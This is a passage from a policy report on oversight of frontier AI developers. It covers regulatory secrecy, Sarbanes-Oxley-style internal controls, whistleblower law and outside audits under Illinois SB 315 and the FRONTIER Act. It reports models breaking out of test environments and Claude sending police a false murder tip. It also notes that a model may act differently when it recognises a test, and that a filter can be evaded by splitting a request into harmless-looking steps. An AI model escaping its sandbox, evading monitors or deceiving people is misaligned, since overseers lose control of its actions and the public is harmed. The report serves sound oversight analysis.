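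Buyers must also trust the regulator to include no more than three weak banks in the group. With a fourth, the average falls to about 98.6 and no bank in the group gets enough. European regulators damaged this kind of trust in 2010. They passed 84 of 91 banks in July, including Ireland's two largest, and in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

This argument for secrecy does not carry over to most AI risks. Hiding which of ten models has a weak safeguard does not reduce the danger to the public. The argument fits better when publication itself would cause the harm, for example by telling attackers about a vulnerability that nobody has fixed.

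### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. Depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review seven weeks later along with many of the confidential examination records.

The records showed that examiners had known about many of the bank's problems. In November 2021 they sent it six findings about how it managed the risk of running short of cash. In 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and later how it measured its exposure to rising interest rates. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the problems as the bank grew and hadn't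 done enough to make sure it quickly fixed the ones they found.

The bank's 2022 accounts showed investors that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, a gap nearly as large as its entire equity. But investors couldn't see that the bank's supervisor had been telling it for over a year to manage its risks better.

Publishing the findings might have forced the bank to fix its problems in 2021, or it might only have started the run earlier. Keeping them secret did remove one source of pressure on the examiners, because nobody outside could ask why the list of unresolved findings kept growing.

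Reform since then has focused on how the Fed judges banks. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its stress-test models and inviting comments on them and on each year's hypothetical recession. The following month it released principles directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. Neither measure lets the public read an examiner's findings about a particular bank. Publishing the models could also let banks exploit them by buying assets the models treat too leniently. An AI regulator that published its exact test questions would face the same problem, because developers could train their models on those questions.

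### Federal access to AI models before release

The US federal government is setting up its own confidential channel for AI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework. The agencies would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would use the test to decide which models are "covered". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

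Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts. Fable 5 came back worldwide after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers have no clear guide to what the government will expect of them.

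On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a broad release on July 8. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer can hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

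The administration's defenders can point out that the order imposes no penalty for staying out, and that the action against Anthropic followed a specific security concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the review "productive". But the Atlantic Council cites a senior official, quoted anonymously by Politico, who said the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours. That account makes cooperation sound less than voluntary. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly.

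The administration finished the framework by August 1 and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Other companies might not take part in the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or say who took part. In June, officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

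The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records in September. The White House replied that parts of the evaluation may be classified, and a spokesperson said officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On October 30 the government withheld key documents despite an agreement it had made in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

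The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 60 pages:

- the framework itself, at seven pages
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, naming the partners cleared for early access

Officials have a reasonable case for withholding some of the messages, because they drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists. Their case seems weaker for withholding the scheme's legal basis or the general rules developers must follow.

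*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise modeled on export control. For decades the government published the thresholds that brought a product under its rules, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without revealing the tests. A developer would then know in advance whether it needed a review, and the public would know if the government had changed the threshold.

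### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The state laws would probably not have required a report, because a mathematical discovery that has injured nobody is not a critical safety incident.

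The government had revealed the existence of the discoveries three days earlier. By December 6 the public had these answers:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are weak? | Withheld |
| How did the companies find the weaknesses, and exactly when? | Withheld |
| Is there an immediate threat? | No, according to the companies and the government |
| Are the new US post-quantum standards affected? | No, according to the companies |
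| What should organisations do? | Move to the post-quantum standards faster |

Post-quantum standards are encryption methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. They use different mathematics, so they don't share the weaknesses. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Experts could study that guidance for clues about what the AI companies had broken, although it was not a list of those methods.

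The case for secrecy is strong here. Large organisations take years to replace their encryption, and even the two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027. An attacker who knew which algorithm was weak could search it for the flaw, using an AI model to help. Defenders can get most of what they need from an announcement that says a problem exists and explains how to avoid it.

But the secrecy protects people only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic warn that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Until the details are released, an organisation with a hundred systems to replace doesn't know which to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, said almost nothing. He understands that the outside experts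 who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and could lose access to further information if they speak. The public therefore has no independent expert to tell it whether "no immediate threat" is right.

The NSA, the main recipient, also has mixed motives because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. Others obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used it in WannaCry in May 2017, disrupting hospitals across England. There is no sign that the agency is holding back a warning this time, since it has urged users to switch.

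The agency apparently does more than decide what to publish. It asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the report is accurate, a government agency tried to halt a line of research without publishing a rule or a reason. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens this kind of role to a secret regulatory regime.

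Anthropic handled a separate discovery about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, more openly. It showed its findings privately to several cryptographers in November and then published them. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of respected cryptographers announced that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice. Rumours of a disaster had spread before publication, but independent experts could settle the matter within days. This case was much easier because the discovery didn't break anything in use, but a similar group could still examine the secret weaknesses and publish its view of the danger without naming the algorithms.

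### Ways to check the regulator

The state AI laws rely on summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. Because there are so few large developers, any interesting detail could identify one, and the office may publish little more than a count. A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incidents occurred, that developers didn't report those that did, or that the narrow legal definition excluded them.

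Summaries would be more useful if they described the regulator's own work. An office could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to read them, how often it asked for more information and how many faults remained open after 90 days. None of this would help an attacker or a rival. If the Fed had published the average age of its unresolved findings at large regional banks, people could have asked about the delays without knowing which bank was in trouble.

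Delayed release reveals more, but the regulator may keep finding reasons to extend the delay. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Replacing weak cryptography takes longer, and if the government waits until every organisation has switched, it may never publish. A better rule would set a final date in advance and require somebody other than the NSA to approve any extension. Even a justified delay harms people who keep using the weak methods, because an eavesdropper can keep recording their encrypted messages and read them once the weakness becomes known.

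Legislatures and government auditors can look at the records without waiting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published preliminary findings on Silicon Valley Bank on the same day as the Fed's review. Both found that supervisors had identified the risks but hadn't acted forcefully enough in time. Unlike the Fed, the GAO wasn't judging its own staff. But its review came after the bank had failed, and audits of AI oversight would have to be routine to help prevent failures.

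Congress could also require prompt notice of incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy mentions, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Courts offer another check, since the judge in Protect Democracy's case can read the withheld records in private and decide whether the reasons for secrecy are valid.

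Secret briefings give legislators little power if they can't discuss what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on an NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because the rules barred him from consulting his staff or outside experts. The public learned of the programme from The New York Times more than two years later. Anyone who reviews secret AI reports on the public's behalf will need technical staff with the same access, and permission to publish at least whether the regulator acted on the warnings it received.

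## Duties inside the company: executives, board, internal audit and staff

A report about an AI incident passes through several people before any regulator sees it. An engineer has to notice the problem, a manager has to take it seriously, and an executive has to approve what goes out. The board may hear about it late or never. Because of the Enron scandal, American law has dealt with this kind of chain most thoroughly in financial reporting.

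### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, helped to run. The board had waived the company's code of conduct to let him do it. In August 2001 an executive named Sherron Watkins warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the deals, to look into her warning, and the firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress that he was not an accountant and had thought the company was in good shape when he left. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large fees from Enron.

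Each of these people could blame somebody else. WorldCom, a telephone company with an even larger accounting fraud, went bankrupt in July 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days. The Act gave each party a duty of its own:

| Who | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and finance chief | Certify every quarterly and annual report, and that they have evaluated the company's controls | 302 |
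| Management | Assess the controls over financial reporting each year and publish the result | 404(a) |
| Audit committee of independent directors | Hire, pay and oversee the auditor; set up a channel for staff complaints, including anonymous ones | 301 |
| Outside auditor | Give its own opinion on the controls | 404(b) |
| Staff | May report suspected fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress without punishment | 806 |

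"Controls" here means the procedures that prevent or catch errors and theft, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also send it.

Suppose a sales manager records next year's orders as this year's income. In its yearly assessment, management should notice that nobody compares orders with delivery dates. If management misses this, the auditor should catch it. A clerk who spots the false dates can go to the audit committee, which can question the auditor without the chief executive's permission. The chief executive has signed the accounts, and faces up to 20 years in prison if found to have wilfully certified a false report.

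Section 404 of the Act makes companies disclose the weaknesses they find in their controls, but the Act doesn't require companies to fix them. A 1977 law already required adequate controls, and Congress was relying on embarrassment, investors and lawsuits to make companies fix the weaknesses they disclosed.

### What section 404 cost and achieved

Companies complained about section 404 more than any other part of the Act, mainly because of its cost. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, cites an estimate that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. Costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, and by roughly another quarter after the audit regulator relaxed its rules in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for the auditor's opinion on their controls, or about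 30% of their total audit fees.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) estimates what the law cost by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. US companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance, so a company at $80 million had to file a report on its controls in 2004, while a similar company at $70 million did not. A sudden difference in costs at the threshold is therefore probably due to the law. A simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the cost, because audit fees were already rising and the scandals would have made auditors more careful anyway.

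Filing the report raised audit fees by 86%. For the average company in the comparison, with a market value of about $135 million, that was roughly $528,000, or 0.4% of its value in a single year. The companies that complied also reported their earnings more cautiously. Iliev found that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

These figures are for small companies in the first year, which is the most expensive. Some companies deliberately kept their size below $75 million, which makes the two groups less alike. For a frontier developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $528,000 would be about 0.1% of revenue, although a proper audit of AI safeguards would probably cost much more.

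The benefits are harder to measure. Auditors judged controls inadequate at 16.9% of the companies they examined in 2005 and at 2.4% in 2010. Either controls improved a lot or auditors and companies became less willing to call a fault a weakness. The second explanation has some support, since only 32.4% of the companies that later had to make a material correction to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand.

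Companies that had admitted a weakness before correcting their accounts were *more* likely to face class actions, official sanctions and the loss of their managers than companies that had kept quiet. The researchers' explanation is that managers who had reported nothing could plausibly say they hadn't known. Dye's disclosure model predicts that firms can benefit from appearing ignorant, and here it seems the managers benefited too.

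Disclosure led many companies to fix serious weaknesses. Of 733 that reported one in the three years to 2006, 59% had fixed it after a year, though 30% were still reporting the same one after three years. Auditors also uncovered 24% of frauds after the Act, up from 6% before it. In a 2013 government survey, 80% of companies said the auditor's review had improved their controls, but only 30% thought it had made investors more confident in them.

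Coates and Srinivasan conclude that nobody can yet say whether the Act was worth its cost. It covered nearly every large listed company at once, which left researchers without a comparison group. They suggest that lawmakers design future rules so that researchers can measure the effects. That will be difficult for frontier AI, because too few developers fall on either side of any threshold to repeat Iliev's method.

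### British boards and their own declarations

Britain regulates the same duties more lightly. Companies listed in London must "comply or explain" under the UK Corporate Governance Code, either following each provision or publishing their reasons for not doing so. This suits unusual companies, but it depends on somebody caring about the explanations. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study of a similar system in the Netherlands, where companies that followed the rule on controls showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Among companies that didn't follow it, the quality of their accounts was unrelated to how fully they explained themselves.

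They also think people exaggerate the contrast between British and US rules, since a US company can keep a weak control for years if it discloses it. The bigger difference is that British companies don't need an auditor's opinion on their controls.

Provision 29 of the Code makes the board responsible. For financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026, the directors must declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were working at the end of the year, and describe any that weren't and what they are doing about them. Companies that use the calendar year as their financial year will make their first declarations in early 2027.

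Provision 29 also covers more than section 404, since it includes operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. If a frontier developer were listed in London, its board would have to decide whether the system that keeps models inside their test environment was a material control and, if so, whether it worked. Section 404 would require such an assessment only if the accounts were at stake. None of the large frontier developers is listed in London, so for now the provision is only an example that other countries could copy.

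Provision 29 is also much of what remains of a larger plan. After Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018, official reviews called for a stronger audit regulator with powers over directors. The government considered American-style rules on controls but chose the Code instead. In July 2024 it promised a bill for the rest of the plan. It dropped the bill in January 2026, citing the burden on business, which left Britain still without a new regulator eight years after Carillion's collapse.

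### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks a lot like Sarbanes-Oxley without the law. President Trump signed the single page on September 29, 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
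2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the faults.

Only the auditor comes from outside the company.

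The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is any standard to audit against. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

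Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method. The accord doesn't explain what makes an auditor or a director independent, whether anyone beyond the board will read the findings, or what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, because plaintiffs are already suing over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

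Trump's main reasons for letting the companies police themselves are economic growth and competition with China. He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution, believes the United States is well ahead, and says the race has no second place, so he won't risk the lead by restricting the companies. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His supporters could add that the companies understand their own models best and can change a control in days, while Congress takes years.

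The incidents of 2026 can support either side. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, though no law required it to. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety staff and published frameworks when their models escaped, so most of what the accord calls for already existed in some form and didn't prevent the escapes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

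The administration doesn't seem to want to rely on self-policing alone either. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that auditors could report to boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance.

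State law could give the accord some force. If a developer writes the four layers into its frontier AI framework, California can fine it for not following them. If it announces an independent audit and then lets the auditor see almost nothing, the announcement might count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer can avoid the risk of that fine by leaving the accord out of its framework, so it's worth checking whether the signatories have included it.

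Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord neither requires executives to certify that the controls work nor protects employees who report that the controls don't work.

### What internal auditors would do

The accord's "internal team" could be an ordinary safety team under a new name, or it could be an internal audit function, which most large banks have and most AI developers lack. Schuett (2023) made the original case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors work for the company and examine how well it manages its risks, but they report to the board, not to the executives whose work they examine.

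Schuett draws on the "Three Lines Model", which many listed companies use to divide responsibility for managing risk. The people who make the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board whether the arrangement works. At an AI developer, engineers would train the model, a safety team would test and monitor it, and internal auditors would check whether the tests measure anything useful and whether bad results reach the board unaltered.

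The accord makes one team responsible for ensuring both that the controls work and that faults get fixed. If that team repairs a monitor and then reports that the monitor works, it is assessing its own repair. To get the benefit Schuett describes, a developer would have to give these two jobs to different people.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what the job would involve. They sort audits by what the auditors examine:

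| Subject | A question the auditors might ask | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Do the access limits, logs and monitors work in daily use? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can delay a release, and who can overrule them? | Slowly | Low |

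Cheaper audits may be a better place to start than they look. In the spring of 2026, an auditor at Anthropic could have asked, without knowing anything about hacking, who reads the records of finished test runs. If the answer had been "nobody", the company might have found the April break-in before July.

Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three models could appear between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. The permanent staff could examine the most sensitive material, such as code and model weights, and the specialists would see only what their task required. The EU's code of practice allows this arrangement. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how the company manages systemic risk,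 and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but each company can decide who does the work.

Internal auditors depend on the people they audit, because executives influence their budget, their careers and often their access to information. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, that audits slow work down, and that the value of an audit depends on whether the individuals involved can recognise bad practices. The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

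The WorldCom fraud shows how internal audit can be obstructed and how it can still work. The company's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, reported partly to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud. When her team began asking about odd accounting entries in the spring of 2002, he asked her to postpone the audit. She continued and took the evidence to the board's audit committee, and in June the company admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion in expenses. The board learned the truth because Cooper had access to the committee and was willing to defy an executive with power over her career. An AI developer could reduce the need for such defiance by letting only the board's audit committee appoint, pay or dismiss the head of audit, though this might not help much at a company whose founders control the board.

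### Staff who report problems

Enron's managers considered both Sherron Watkins's warning and what to do about her. Within days, a company lawyer had asked outside counsel about the risks of dismissing her, and counsel replied that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

Employees can check all the other channels because they know what went into them. A developer might redact an embarrassing result as a trade secret, decide that an escape doesn't meet the legal definition of an incident, give an auditor only half the logs, or send the board a softened summary. The public, the regulator, the auditor and the directors would each have trouble noticing, but the engineer who ran the test would know.

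California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

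Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

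The ban on silencing contracts addresses a practice that OpenAI has already used. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors, or a product engineer who comes across a hidden log. That engineer may be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. New York and Illinois also have general whistleblower laws. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to the press or to the victim. If an Anthropic employee had wanted to warn the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip before the company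 did, SB 53 would probably not have protected them, because the tip posed no catastrophic risk and a city police force is not one of the law's listed recipients.

Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests modest expectations for whistleblower protections. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or moved to a lesser role. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the Act's first three years, fewer than 4% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage. Congress later added rewards, and since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Similar rewards would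 do little under SB 53, because 30% of the maximum fine is $300,000, and many employees at frontier developers earn more than that in a year.

### What an AI executive could certify

Requiring chief executives to certify safety as they certify accounts could strengthen the accord, but the wording of the accounting certificate would cause problems. Under the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, officers certify "based on the officer's knowledge" that a report contains no material untruth, so an executive who knows very little can sign honestly. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under that law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

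The Act tries to close this gap by also requiring officers to certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. An AI certificate would need the same clause. In September 2026, before Anthropic discovered the false tip, its executives could have honestly certified that they knew of no such case, but they would have had more difficulty certifying that the company had searched for one.

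Accountants also have long-standing rules for making and revising the many estimates that accounts contain, such as how many customers will never pay. Nobody has agreed on comparable rules for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

Even a perfect test record can leave room for many failures. If a safeguard survives 300 independent attacks without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. Over a million real attempts, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real attacks and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

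Some statements would still be fit to sign:

| Statement | Could an executive certify it? |
|---|---|
| "We ran every test in our framework, and these are all the results." | Yes, because an auditor can compare it with the records |
| "We searched all test runs from January to June for unauthorised internet access, using this method." | Yes |
| "Our monitor covered 97% of internal agent sessions last quarter." | Yes, if the company defines a session |
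| "Our tests would have revealed a dangerous ability." | Only as an opinion, with the reasons and the main doubts |
| "The model is safe." | No |

One objection is that executives would sign narrowly true statements and present them as proof of safety. Another, drawn from the section 404 evidence, is that lawyers will advise against looking too hard for weaknesses if admitting one brings lawsuits and silence doesn't. Requiring executives to certify the search as well as the result partly answers this, because failing to look would itself be a violation. The penalties would also have to apply to false statements and missing searches, not to reported weaknesses.

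An executive who can't truthfully sign one of the lines should have to cross it out and explain why to the board committee before the company releases the model or gives it to staff. The directors might still approve the release or staff use, but they couldn't later claim they hadn't been told about the problem.

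## What an outside audit examines and what the auditor may see

An executive's certificate is still the company vouching for itself. An outsider can check it, but how useful the check is depends on the question the outsider has to answer and the records the company opens. Illinois will require one kind of audit from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require two kinds. The EU's code of practice calls for outside testers, whose job differs from that of the auditors.

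### Keeping a promise and controlling a risk

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's safeguards reduce the risk enough. A developer can pass a compliance audit without deceiving anyone and still fail an adequacy assessment.

Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. In its framework, the developer says it will test the filter on a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests before each release, and will release the model only if the filter blocks at least 95% of them. The developer runs the test on time, finds that the filter blocks 970 requests, and publishes the figure.

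A compliance auditor finds the test record, confirms the count of 970 and the date, and passes the developer. An adequacy assessor uses the same figure to estimate how likely someone who keeps trying is to succeed. If each new phrasing has an independent 3% chance of getting through, a person who tries 50 phrasings has a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. The assessor also notices that every request on the list asks for everything at once, and finds that the filter misses most of them when someone splits them into harmless-looking steps. The assessor therefore fails the developer, even though it kept every promise it made.

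Conversely, a company can have an excellent filter and still break its framework, for example by allowing outside biologists only eight days of testing when the framework promises ten. Someone who compared only the two compliance reports would conclude that this company was the more dangerous one.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this a significant step beyond what California and New York require (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's text specifies who does the audit, what it covers and what the developer has to hand over.

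A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The state doesn't license or approve auditors. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

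The auditor checks compliance only with "this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risk and avoid misleading statements. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in section 15, or the whistleblower rules, which are in section 20. An auditor who came across an unreported incident could probably still write about it, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. But an auditor could also keep to the text of section 10 and not ask whether any incidents went unreported.

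The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must describe and explain any material deviation, but does not have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the company appoints and empowers the senior people in charge of them. This may be the most useful part, since it gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the head of safety has ever managed to delay a release.

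The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It also mentions only "materials", not staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could fairly argue that nobody can assess internal controls without talking to the people who operate them, but an uncooperative company could try to provide only documents.

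The developer may also impose security rules. It can require the auditor to read the material on company premises, and it can restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of material. These rules are a nuisance for an auditor reading a framework or board minutes, but they could prevent an auditor from searching logs effectively. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three break-ins. If each break-in took up one run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000 runs, which would take almost 3,000 hours at two minutes each.

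An auditor who can run search software over all the logs, on the company's own machines if necessary, doesn't need to take copies away. The Act permits that arrangement, but it also permits one in which the auditor can only read documents on site and can't take notes.

The audit report must describe the auditor's method and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. It doesn't have to list what the developer refused to show. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks the Act's publication rules. The penalty clause doesn't mention withholding documents, so to fine a developer for it, the state would have to argue that an audit without them isn't the audit the Act requires. A bad audit result isn't itself a violation, but failing to follow the framework is.

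New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require developers to hire an auditor, although some reports say it does. It requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, and to state in its transparency report how far they took part, so a company could comply by reporting that no outside assessor took part. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts the two states on this point, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among the features that distinguish Illinois. The confusion may come from early drafts of New York's bill, which included a yearly audit.

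### The two layers of the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill treats checking compliance and assessing adequacy as separate jobs, and a developer's size determines whether it needs one or both.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers: over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Very large developers: over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
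| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Timing | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Records, staff and systems; the developer may require on-site review and limit copying | Unredacted records, staff and systems; any restriction must be narrowly tailored |

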